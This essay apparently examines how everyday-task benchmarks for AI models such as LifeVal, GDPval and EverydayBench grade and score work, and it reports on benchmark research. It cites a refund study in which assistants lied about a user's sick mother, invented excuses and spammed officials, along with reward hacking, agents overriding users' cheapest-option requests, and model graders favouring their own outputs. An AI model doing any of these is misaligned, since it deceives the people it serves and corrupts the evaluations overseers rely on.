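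ClawBench uses real websites, so it keeps nearly all their awkwardness, such as slow pages, confusing menus and forms that reject valid phone numbers. LifeVal's simulated sites can be awkward only in ways that someone built into them. In the results published with ClawBench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks. That figure is several model generations old and is not directly comparable with Astra's 80.6%, which may include partial credit. The real sites in ClawBench can change, so a later model may face a different test. ClawBench also blocks the last step, so it doesn't show whether the shop would have accepted the order.

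VibeLifeBench's 200 tasks each extend over simulated weeks, while a LifeVal task has a starting state, a single request and a result. Many errands are slow for reasons that have little to do with how fast anyone works. A family might choose a nanny on Monday, hear on Thursday that she has taken another job, and learn the following week that the kindergarten has a place after all, so they need someone only in the afternoons. An assistant that produced an excellent shortlist on the first day would still have to notice these changes and remember what the parents had already rejected. LifeVal's limit of eight hours per attempt allows for long tasks, but OpenAI describes no events that happen while the model is working and change what the user needs.

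CL-bench Life focuses on messy, incomplete records. Its 405 tasks require models to reason from material such as disorganized group chats and fragmentary traces of what someone has been doing. The best of the ten leading models in the published results solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. The share of tasks solved is a stricter measure than LifeVal's average, but these results fit well with OpenAI's finding that models have trouble with information scattered through old conversations.

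The records in CL-bench Life are also messier than a ChatGPT history usually is. A chatbot conversation has two participants, and the chatbot answers every message straight away. In a family's group chat, three people may be planning a birthday while a fourth asks about the car. When an aunt writes "Thursday is fine", a model has to work out which question she is answering and whether her message on Wednesday changed that answer.

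## How the work is graded

A task such as planning a birthday has no single correct answer that can be written down in advance, unlike a question such as what an aunt was replying to when she wrote "Thursday is fine". So makers of practical tests usually either ask professionals to compare finished work or have a model grade it against a rubric. LifeVal uses model graders built on GPT-5.6, which is also one of the models OpenAI tests.

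### Matching an answer to a key

With an answer key, a program or a model grader checks whether the model's answer matches the one the question writer recorded as correct. This grading is cheap, and anyone who repeats it should get the same result.

An answer key covers only the final answer, so a model that makes two mistakes but still reaches the right number gets full marks. Exact matching can also be too strict, because a small difference in calculation or formatting can cause an answer to be marked wrong. This may explain some of the gap in GPT-Rosalind's results on LifeSciBench, where OpenAI reports that it passed 14.8% of the numeric tasks and 24.0% of those that ask for a sequence or structure, compared with 36.1% of all tasks. OpenAI still considers these failures meaningful, since many laboratory workflows need outputs that are exact enough to use directly. That seems right, because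 a DNA sequence for editing a gene is not much use if it is only nearly correct.

OpenAI can check some parts of a LifeVal task almost mechanically. For example, the simulated airline's records show whether the model booked a seat from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March. But they don't show whether the traveller would have preferred a flight two hours later, or whether the model told the truth while making the booking.

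### Comparing two pieces of work

For GDPval's 220 published tasks, OpenAI recruited additional professionals from each occupation as graders. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues used these rankings to calculate how often each model's work beat or matched a human professional's.

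OpenAI tested seven models. It ran each one three times on every task and had three people grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work.

The advantage of comparing designs is that nobody has to define a good jig in advance. An engineer who sees two designs can weigh whatever turns out to matter, including things that a list of criteria would have left out. But a comparison shows only which design is better, so a model can win with a jig that no factory would build if the human professional's design is even worse. The engineer also has only drawings to judge, because nobody builds the jig and tries to reel cable with it.

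Appearance also affects the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially strong on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Appearance is reasonable to grade because clients care how a report looks, but a crooked slide is easier to notice in an hour than a wrong formula in a workbook.

Formatting can affect how experts grade the work. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its work more rigorously and look at its documents as images. This eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The prompt also included instructions to check for correctness, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

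The comparisons were not completely blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have been able to tell which model had produced the work. Bias could affect GDPval's main measure even if experts guessed only that an AI had done the work, since those who resent AI could mark it down and enthusiasts could mark it up.

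Professionals often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with about half the time expected by chance. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as "only 5% below" the agreement between humans.

That comparison makes the automated grader look better than it is. Suppose that 82% of experts prefer the same deliverable on every task. Two experts picked at random would then agree about 71% of the time, as they do in GDPval, but a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with 82% of experts. The experts are probably unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on others, which lowers the highest possible agreement rate towards 71%. So, leaving ties aside, the automated grader falls between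 5 and 16 points short of that maximum.

Disagreement between human graders also affects the results less than you might expect from the 71% figure, because OpenAI averages nine comparisons per task. The errors of a harsh accountant and a lenient one partly cancel out, but if the automated grader favors long reports, averaging nine runs won't remove that bias. OpenAI still recommends grading GDPval with human experts, and because of the automated grader's limitations, it doesn't offer automated results for all 220 tasks.

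### Writing the criteria first

With a rubric, an expert decides how to judge the work before there is any to look at. Unlike GDPval's comparisons, this doesn't require a human deliverable.

In HealthBench, the physicians' criteria include facts that the reply must contain and jargon that it should avoid. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, checks whether the reply meets each criterion. According to HTN, the score is the total for the criteria met, measured against the maximum possible.

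HealthBench has 48,562 different criteria, Fierce Healthcare reports. A physician who spent a minute on each would need more than 800 hours to grade one model's replies. Narrow criteria probably make grading by an AI model more reliable, because deciding whether a reply mentions a drug interaction takes less judgement than deciding which of two replies is better.

OpenAI put every LifeSciBench task through at least two rounds of expert review before using it. The reviews had to rest on either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among reviewers in the field. Another 453 reviewers, who had not written any of the tasks, then assessed them, and in 96.5% of their ratings they agreed that a task was scientifically grounded and answerable. This is good evidence that the questions are sound, but it doesn't measure how accurately anyone marked the answers. The 90% rule also keeps out questions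 on which competent scientists disagree, which are common in research.

Rubrics can give a lot of credit to work that nobody could use, a problem that comparison mostly avoids. GPT-Rosalind had an average normalised score of 0.576 out of 1 on LifeSciBench but passed only 36.1% of the tasks, with a pass mark of 70%. On 109 tasks it earned at least half of the credit but passed less than a fifth of the time. OpenAI says that in such cases a model may find the relevant evidence but miss a key constraint or leave a calculation incomplete. Similarly, a shortlist of nannies could meet nine criteria out of ten but fail the requirement that none of them smoke.

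The criteria can also go out of date. The writer of a shopping task can't know what a dishwasher will cost on the day a model answers. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a test of tasks in shopping, food, gaming and DIY, deals with this by checking whether the relevant parts of a response are grounded in the web pages that the model retrieved. This would catch a price the model invented, but not an incorrect price it copied from a shop's website.

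All this assumes that experts can agree on the criteria. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on MentalHealthBench, and when announcing it criticised most earlier tests for measuring success with broad, predefined criteria. But more specific criteria may not settle experts' disagreements, because there is evidence that these often don't come from vague wording.

At Stanford, Kiana Jafari and colleagues asked three board-certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists often disagreed, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing*, and Jafari says disagreement is greatest when users are suicidal or at risk of harming themselves. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that experts may differ because they hold "fundamentally different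 views" of what a good response is. If so, averaging their ratings may produce a score that none of them would defend. The same response may also help one user and harm another because the users differ in ways the expert can't see.

### LifeVal's two graders

The LifeVal paper explains how OpenAI grades the benchmark, according to 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准* (2026), published on Ifeng. Some early readers, including Park in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, concluded that OpenAI had not disclosed this, but Park was working from the announcement page, which doesn't explain the grading.

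According to 新智元, OpenAI built two graders on GPT-5.6. One checks that the model carried out the task, for example that it bought the ticket rather than pretending to. The other looks for reward hacking, which means getting a high mark by exploiting the test or the grader instead of doing the task as intended. A model that tries to take a shortcut through the code behind a simulated website gets zero for that attempt.

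新智元 also lists at least three rounds of cross-checking by human experts among the measures against cheating. This probably refers to the reviews described in the LifeVal paper, in which at least three people looked at each task before OpenAI used it, rather than to checks of the grades. Those reviews improve the tasks and the rubrics, but they can't correct a grader that later misreads a model's work.

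新智元 gives no figure for how often LifeVal's graders agree with people, which would be the most useful fact about them. GDPval's 66% agreement rate can't be used instead, because it comes from a different, older grader that had to choose between deliverables. GPT-5.6 may well do better, since checking work against a list is easier. But LifeVal's rubrics also depend on a person's old conversations and on web pages, and a mistake about any of these could lead to the wrong mark.

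Checking only whether a model finished the job can also miss how it did the work. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. They could read the live web and send emails, which Vals AI intercepted and answered as if it were the recipients. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, including 50 to the local MP's office. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 told five organisations that the user's mother was ill and falsely said the illness had delayed the claim. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user couldn't complete her bank's identity checks, such as that she was abroad.

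Nobody could get this refund, so a grader that checked only for the money would have failed all six assistants. If the train company had given in, that grader would have given Fable full marks for a lie about a sick woman. The grader for reward hacking might not catch the lie either, because Fable deceived the train company and left the test's software alone. A rubric could forbid lying and sharing medical details, but only if the task writer thought of this beforehand, and people who ask for help with a refund don't usually expect to need such rules.

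Giving zero for reward hacking is sensible if the grader recognises it reliably. But as cheating becomes rarer, a larger share of the grader's accusations will be false. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly accuses 2% of honest attempts. About two out of three accusations would then be false, and each false one would wipe out the marks for honest work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so this problem may be growing. At these rates, false accusations would lower the average only slightly, by about 2% of the marks for honest attempts. The effect would be more serious if the grader tended to mistake unusual but legitimate uses of a website for exploits, because stronger models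 might find more such uses.

### When the grader is a relative

OpenAI's chart of LifeVal results includes GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-5.6 grades its own work as well as that of three earlier models and one later one.

There is good evidence that model graders can favour their own responses and those of related models. In *Play Favorites*, Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) studied nine model graders using more than 5,000 responses that human experts had also rated. A good model may deserve the high marks it gives itself, so they used the human ratings to separate favouritism from quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own responses higher than the human ratings justified. They also favoured other models from their own families.

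In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour their own answers when grading, using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Much of the apparent favouritism was deserved, because better models gave better answers and were also better judges. But graders still tended to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong, and stronger models did so more. Having the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced this effect.

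These studies used models much older than GPT-5.6, and their graders mostly had more freedom than a grader with a detailed rubric. A criterion such as "the plan is clear and easy to follow" leaves much more room for favouritism than one such as "every candidate has a CPR certificate".

Related models may also share mistakes. If GPT-5.6 and Astra both get a rule about food aid in Texas wrong in the same way, the grader will miss the error in Astra's form unless the rubric states the rule correctly. Removing the model's name or disguising its style would not prevent this, because the cause is a shared mistake rather than favouritism.

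For LifeVal, the most awkward comparison is between GPT-5.6 and Astra. They score 80.0% and 80.6% at the setting OpenAI uses for its main chart, and 82.6% and 82.5% at maximum reasoning effort. If GPT-5.6 graded its own work one point too generously, that would be enough to hide a real improvement in Astra. A general bias towards OpenAI's models would be harder to notice, because it could raise all five scores without changing their order, and the chart includes no rival model for comparison.

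OpenAI could check for this by having models from other companies regrade a sample. The results may not change much. On 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, three model graders from different vendors ranked 20 models in nearly the same order. But graders can produce similar rankings and still give different scores, and the 80.6% figure depends on the scores themselves.

Bias is less of a concern with GDPval, because its main results come from human experts, who ranked a competitor's model first. That ranking shows that OpenAI did not design a procedure its own models were bound to win, though it doesn't prove that the graders were unbiased.

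### Whose preference counts

LifeVal's task writers are close to the right judges of a personal task, because they draw on their own lives and write the rubric themselves. That is better than having a stranger decide what a family should want. But a rubric fixes the writer's preferences before they see any results, and people often discover what they want by looking at what is available. A parent who asked for someone at $25 to $30 an hour might be happy with an excellent candidate at $31, but recommending that candidate would count as a mistake under the rubric.

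The writers also replaced personal details with invented ones, so the preferences some of them describe may not exactly match their own. Even so, they could judge the finished work better than anyone else. OpenAI could show them a sample of shortlists and meal plans, ask which they would accept, and compare their answers with the graders' marks. This would cost far less than GDPval's human grading, and it would test whether the graders' marks match the writers' judgments, which is the part of LifeVal that most needs testing.

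Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. For CoVal, a collection of public preferences about AI responses, OpenAI gathered an average of 15.4 rubric items per prompt from people who often wanted different things. It then made a smaller version, CoVal-core, which is more coherent because it keeps only highly rated items that don't conflict. But when a task involves a dinner or a kindergarten, the items people disagree about may be the ones that matter to the user.

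A model could instead try to predict what the user would choose. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) had people and models make choices over the same stories. A model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This seems to support using models as graders, but the arithmetic that applied to GDPval's experts may explain part of it. A model that always picks the more popular option will match more people than a randomly chosen person will. It will also be wrong about everyone with unusual tastes, who most need a personal assistant that adapts to them.

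More information about the individual should help, but the evidence is mixed. *BehaviorBench* (Heinecke, 2026) warns that simulated users can differ systematically from real ones. It tests models on the records of 2,000 digital wallets used for trading in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Models had to predict each user's final position in a market and their individual trades. Giving the models information about the user improved predictions of the position more consistently than predictions of the trades. Betting is very different from choosing a kindergarten, but a grader that has read someone's old conversations may also understand fairly well what they think and still be wrong about what they would do.

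Personal information can also lead a model to act against the user's wishes, and this is very hard to see in a single result. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for users whose emails and profiles they could read. Eight of the models systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made the same requests. Some agents did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option.

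Graders can catch the last of these failures if the rubric states the lowest price. The others are harder to catch. A $900 flight for a wealthy traveller may have a better departure time, and a grader that sees only this traveller's task could reasonably accept it. Mireshghallah detected the pattern by giving agents the same request from users with different amounts of money. LifeVal's graders mark each attempt against the rubric for its own task, so they could give all of those flights good marks.

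## How grades become a headline score

After graders mark every attempt at every task, OpenAI combines the hundreds of marks into one number. The same five pieces of work can score 81%, 40% or 20%, depending on the formula.

### Three ways to score the same work

LifeVal's score is the average reward. Each item in a LifeVal rubric is worth a certain number of points, and OpenAI tells the grader to score each item independently, so a model can earn part of the marks for a task. The reward for an attempt lies between 0 and 1, and is presumably the points earned divided by the points available. OpenAI averages the attempts at each task and then averages the tasks:

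average reward = (mean reward on task 1 + … + mean reward on task 169) ÷ 169

GDPval uses the win-or-tie rate, which depends on comparisons with a professional's work:

win-or-tie rate = (comparisons the model wins + comparisons it ties) ÷ all comparisons

A strict pass rate ignores partial success:

strict pass rate = tasks on which the work reaches a set bar ÷ all tasks

Suppose a model attempts five errands, once each, and a competent person does the same five for comparison. The marks below are invented.

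| Errand | Share of rubric points | What went wrong | Compared with the person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to Geneva | 100% | Nothing | Equal |
| Shortlist of nannies | 90% | One candidate smokes | Worse |
| A week of dinners | 85% | Slightly over budget | Better |
| Food aid form | 75% | Filled in but never submitted | Worse |
| Health records in one PDF | 55% | Two hospital visits missing | Worse |

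The average reward is 81%. The model wins one comparison and ties another, so its win-or-tie rate is 40%. Only the flight earned full marks, so the strict pass rate is 20% if passing requires full marks.

All three figures are correct, but each can mislead. The average includes a score of 75% for the food aid form, although the family won't get any aid until someone submits it. The win-or-tie rate would change if a more careful person had planned the dinners. The strict pass rate depends heavily on the pass mark. At 70%, the mark used in LifeSciBench, the model would pass four out of five errands, including the form it never submitted.

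This is why GPT-6 Astra's 80.6% doesn't mean that it completed 80.6% of the tasks. At most 80.6% of its attempts can have been perfect, and only if all the others earned nothing. Any partial credit lowers that share. If the imperfect attempts earned half marks on average, 61% of attempts were perfect, and if they averaged 70%, 35% were.

OpenAI doesn't publish the full distribution of marks, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these is closest. A perfect mark is also a demanding standard, because a meal plan that loses a point for presentation may still be good. But the gap between an average and a pass rate can be large. On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind had an average of 0.576 and a pass rate of 36.1%.

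Averaging over repeated attempts also hides how consistent a model is. A model might score 80% on a task because every attempt earned 80%, or because four attempts out of five were perfect and the other earned nothing. LifeVal's score would be the same in both cases. But most people ask for an errand only once, so in the second case one user in five would get nothing useful.

### Scores from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

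OpenAI's main chart shows the average reward for each of five models, all at xhigh reasoning effort. Park took the scores and release dates from the chart's underlying data. The last column shows how much each new model narrowed the gap between the previous model's score and 100%, as a share of that gap.

| Model | Released | Average reward | Gain in points | Share of the shortfall made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
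| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 49.3% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 73.0% | 23.8 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77.4% | 4.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 80.0% | 2.5 | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 80.6% | 0.6 | 3% |

(Park calculated the gains before rounding, so some differ slightly from the scores shown.)

More than three-quarters of the year's improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Part of that gain may have little to do with how well the models handle errands. GPT-5.2 was the only one of the five models that ran out of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, before giving a final answer. A model that stops halfway through a benefits form loses marks for everything it didn't reach.

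Each model made up a smaller share of the remaining shortfall, so this slowdown isn't explained by the fact that gains in points have to shrink as a score approaches 100%. The timing of the releases doesn't explain it either, because the scores rose by more than eight points a month between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but by about a third of a point a month between GPT-5.6 and Astra.

The chart leaves out several models that were available when OpenAI published it on 2 November, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as OpenAI's model for everyday work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol outscores GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal at a much lower cost. The article gives no LifeVal result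 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also doesn't give the size of GPT-6.2 Sol's lead, so we can't tell whether progress has picked up again or the new model has added another fraction of a point.

### Whether 0.6 points means anything

Any average over 169 tasks depends partly on which tasks happened to be chosen. The standard error is roughly how far the average would typically move if OpenAI replaced its tasks with 169 others of the same kind. It equals the spread of the task scores (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

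OpenAI doesn't publish the spread of Astra's task scores. If it is 25 points, which seems plausible, the standard error is 25 ÷ √169, or about 1.9 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so Astra's score would be between 77% and 84%. Even if Astra scored either zero or full marks on every task, the spread would be about 40 points and the standard error only about 3.

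The charts in the LifeVal paper show 95% intervals, but these seem to cover only part of the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI says it repeatedly draws new samples from the grades for each task, then averages over the same 169 tasks. This estimates how much a model's score would vary if it tried those tasks again. It doesn't estimate how much the score would vary with a different set of tasks, which matters more to users because their own tasks aren't among the 169.

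Comparing two models on the same tasks removes much of that luck. If the test happens to include an unusually nasty tax return, it will pull down both models' scores and hardly affect the difference between them. If both models' scores have a spread of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is

25 × √(2 × (1 − r)) ÷ √169

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on each task. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same tasks are hard for both models to exactly the same degree. With no correlation, which is what you'd expect if each model had its own random set of tasks, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.9 points.

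By the usual standard, a gain counts as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error. A gain of 0.6 points would therefore need a standard error of about 0.3, which requires a correlation of almost 0.99. Two models' scores are unlikely to correlate that closely, partly because the same model can do well on a task one day and badly the next. GPT-5.6's gain of 2.5 points over GPT-5.5 meets the standard if the correlation is at least about 0.8, which is quite possible. The gain of 23.8 points meets it on any reasonable assumption.

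The choice of tasks doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether Astra is better on these particular tasks, but luck between attempts still does. If scores on the same task typically vary by 15 points between attempts, and OpenAI made four attempts at each task, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, which is still larger than the gain.

The order of the two models also changes with reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 scores 82.6% and Astra 82.5%. For most other tests, OpenAI's launch page for Astra lists each model's best score at any effort, and doing the same for LifeVal would put GPT-5.6 ahead. Raising the effort from xhigh to maximum added 2.6 points for GPT-5.6 and 1.9 for Astra, several times the difference between the two models.

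So LifeVal gives no good reason to think that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at everyday tasks. It doesn't show that they are equally good either. With a standard error of 0.9 points, these scores are consistent with Astra really being two points better.

### Why the gains have shrunk

The test may have a ceiling well below 100%. A rubric may contain a mistake, a stored web page may have changed, or the writer may have wanted something that can't be inferred from the task. If such problems put 15% of the points out of reach, a perfect assistant would score 85%, and both models at maximum effort would already be close to that. Their scores at that setting are only 0.1 points apart, which suggests a ceiling, but two equally capable models would also score about the same on a test without one.

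OpenAI looked for faults of this kind. People reviewed the tasks, and a model attempted them. A second model sorted the first model's failures by whether they came from the rubric, the prompt or context, the environment, or the first model itself. The second model then suggested corrections, and people decided whether to make them. This should have removed many impossible criteria, but it was less likely to find criteria that were too easy, because undeserved marks leave no failure to investigate.

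If there is a ceiling, it varies by task. Yang gives scores for three of the published examples: 98.0% for organising volunteers before a flood, 93.1% for finding and enrolling in a kindergarten, and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. Their average is 93.8%, compared with about 81% for Astra on the whole test, so someone who judged LifeVal by these examples would expect models to score higher than Astra does.

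The high scores on OpenAI's examples aren't strong evidence that it picked flattering ones. If half of all LifeVal tasks score above 90%, three tasks drawn at random would all score that high one time in eight. But the examples do imply that models score much lower on other tasks. If half the tasks averaged 93.8%, the other half would have to average about 67% to give an overall score of 80.6%. The lower-scoring tasks would help most in explaining the slowdown, and publishing a few of them with the models' work would show whether models lost marks because of bad tasks or bad answers.

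The grader could also make scores level off if it consistently fails to award points the model has earned, because even perfect work would then lose marks. Random errors in both directions would make small differences harder to detect, but they wouldn't make scores level off.

OpenAI has some evidence against this. It asked 17 people to mark GPT-5.5's work on 30 tasks, with one attempt per task, using the same rubrics as the automated grader, GPT-5.6. The people gave an average of 83.61% and GPT-5.6 gave 84.20%. The correlation between their marks was 0.864, so the two sets share about three-quarters of their variation. This is reassuring for an automated grader, and is much more direct evidence than anything carried over from GDPval could be.

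However, thirty attempts are too few to reliably measure a difference of one or two points. If both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.864 gives the difference between their averages a standard error of about 2.4 points. The result is therefore consistent with GPT-5.6 being anywhere from about four points harsher than people to five points more generous. The difference OpenAI found, 0.59 points, is about as large as Astra's gain over GPT-5.6. The check also covered only GPT-5.5's work, so it doesn't test whether GPT-5.6 grades its own work more generously than Astra's.

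The remaining possibility is that the models have stopped improving at something LifeVal measures. It probably isn't operating a computer, because Astra made large gains there while barely improving on LifeVal. Its launch page reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1%. It may be browsing, since Astra led by only about one point on BrowseComp, which tests finding information that is hard to locate online.

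OpenAI reports that the most stable kind of failure, meaning the one that has changed least from model to model, is wrong information or recommendations. It may not be the kind that loses the most marks. A weakness at finding the right facts would also fit this kind of failure. For example, a model that clicks through kindergarten websites faster will still recommend the wrong kindergarten if it has overlooked that the child needs to be near a grandparent.

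OpenAI calculates the "failure rate" in the LifeVal paper as one minus the average reward. Astra's failure rate of about 19% is therefore the share of marks it lost, including marks lost on errands that mostly went well.

New losses may also have offset improvements. If Astra gained three points through greater ability but lost two and a half by leaving more required actions undone, its score would rise by only half a point despite a considerable change in its behaviour.

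A ceiling combined with trouble finding personal information seems the most likely explanation, mainly because Astra made such large gains on other tests. OpenAI could check this at modest cost by having the task writers review the marks Astra lost and say which it deserved to lose. A later model's score would also help if it was higher by several points.

### What a human baseline adds

GDPval's scores have risen much further than LifeVal's, and they are easier to interpret because each one compares a model with a professional. GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In the original 2025 paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 scored roughly 40%. By December 2025, OpenAI put GPT-5.2 at about 71% and the more expensive GPT-5.2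 Pro at 74.1%, and called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform at or above human expert level.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score slightly above 50%. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, two equally good workers would each win 45% and have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore a little further behind the professionals than its score of 47.6% suggests, while GPT-5.2 was probably ahead of them on these tasks.

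OpenAI's models took about 15 months to gain 26 points, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and then about four months to gain another 31. Patwardhan and colleagues had described the earlier progress as roughly linear. The quality of the work may not have jumped as suddenly as the scores, because when a model's work is almost as good as a professional's, a modest improvement can turn many narrow losses into narrow wins. An average reward rises more gradually, since a slightly better spreadsheet earns slightly more points.

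GDPval's scores also have a margin of error. Making nine comparisons per task reduces it less than adding new tasks would, because comparisons on the same task tend to go the same way. The standard error of Claude's 47.6% is somewhere between about 1.1 points, if its 1,980 comparisons were all independent, and about 3.4 points, if the nine on each task always went the same way.

GDPval and LifeVal scores can't be compared directly. GPT-5.2's scores of about 71% on GDPval and 49.3% on LifeVal don't show that it was better at office work than at errands. A professional's report might earn only 60% against a detailed rubric, and a model's report could beat it with 65%.

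OpenAI's launch tables for Astra contain no GDPval result, and EconoTimes (2026), in an article about Astra's scores on a different test, says that OpenAI reported none. The omission is surprising because OpenAI associated Astra with artificial general intelligence, which the company's charter defines in terms of economically valuable work.

OpenAI reports no human baseline for LifeVal, so we don't know how well anyone, even a task writer, would do on the 169 tasks with the same files, websites and rubrics. The 80.6% score could be better than most people would get, or much worse.

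A careful person would not necessarily score close to 100% on LifeVal. The LifeVal paper mentions two tests of computer use, WebArena and OSWorld, on which people originally scored about 78% and 72%, while the first AI agents scored 14% and 12%. Astra would be ahead of people if they scored 75% on LifeVal, but it would be losing more than six times as many marks as they do if they scored 97%.

A human score would also help to find the highest score achievable on LifeVal. A model loses marks when a LifeVal request is confusing, and if capable people lost the same marks, OpenAI would have good reason to suspect the task. Confusing requests are less of a problem in GDPval, which compares the model's work with a professional's. The professional may have struggled with the same request, so the comparison remains reasonably fair.

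Comparisons have another advantage, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. OpenAI could keep measuring progress by replacing the professionals' work with the output of stronger and stronger models. That would avoid saturation, but a rate of 60% against another model wouldn't show how the work compares with a person's, so it couldn't extend the series that began with GPT-4o's 13.7%.

LifeVal has a less obvious human baseline than GDPval, which compares a model with a professional because employers already pay professionals for such work. A parent looking for a nanny could ask a friend or pay an agency, but most parents do the search themselves, and they already know everything that the model has to look for in old conversations. That would give parents a large advantage, but they would also be the right people to compare the model with, because they decide whether to hand over the job.

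## What tests by other groups find

Whether a parent gives AI a task depends less on the average quality of its work than on how often the work is good enough to use without changes. Researchers from Stanford and nine other institutions built *EverydayBench* to measure this. Other groups have studied much the same question for paid work, and their results are relevant to OpenAI's GDPval scores.

### A fixed standard with open answers

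EverydayBench's 77 tasks cover eight areas, including shopping, travel, health and careers. One task is to find a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking. Many bags would qualify, and the list changes with prices, so an answer key would be out of date almost immediately.

The Stanford team therefore decided what a good answer must achieve before any agent started work, and left the agent free to choose the answer. Each request has 7.6 success criteria on average. At least three people drew up the criteria for each task and had to agree at every step. The criteria include needs that a user would probably not think to mention. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, needs advice on cold weather.

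The team checks each criterion in one of three ways. In a task about renting a studio flat, for example, a program recalculates the monthly cost and compares it with the user's limit. A model reads the listings that the agent cited and checks that they support the stated rent and move-in date. A model grader assesses criteria that require judgement, such as whether the recommendation would help someone choose between flats.

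The grader then marks each part of the deliverable from 1 to 5, taking the results of the other checks into account. To pass, the work needs a weighted average of at least 85% and no part below 3, so work that earns 4 on every part fails with 80%.

The grader is GPT-5.4, and the team compared its marks with those of two people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the marks for 72 parts of deliverables, kappa was 0.63 between GPT-5.4 and the people, and 0.64 between the two people. On whether a web page supports a claim, GPT-5.4 agreed with the people somewhat less than they agreed with each other (0.71 against 0.81). The team also planted 472 errors in agents' work, such as an altered price or a citation to the wrong page. The full procedure caught 91% of them, while a model that gave each piece of work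 one overall mark caught 81%. The full procedure also objected to 12% of the claims that the team had not altered, so it probably marks sound work down slightly.

Agents work on the live web, so their answers go out of date. When the team had the same set of outputs judged again later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30, because the cited pages had changed and no longer supported claims that had been correct. The agents weren't at fault, since a person who asks for a bag today wants today's price. But scores are comparable only if outputs are judged soon after the agents produce them. When the team ran three agents again after 30 days and judged the new outputs promptly, scores did not generally decline and the agents ranked in the same order.

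### Half the tasks, at best

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first in *EverydayBench*, each with a strict pass rate of 54.55%, or 42 of 77 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed 49.35%, or 38 tasks. *EverydayBench* tested 23 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, and 32.30% of the 1,771 runs passed.

A lead of four tasks is small, because each agent attempted each task once, and with 77 tasks the standard error of a pass rate near 50% is almost 6 points. The order also depends on the kind of task. Astra passed ten of the 13 tasks that asked for a custom-made product, one more than Opus or Fable, but only four of the 11 that asked for an analysis. The grader is an OpenAI model, so a bias toward its own developer's models can't explain why Anthropic's models came first.

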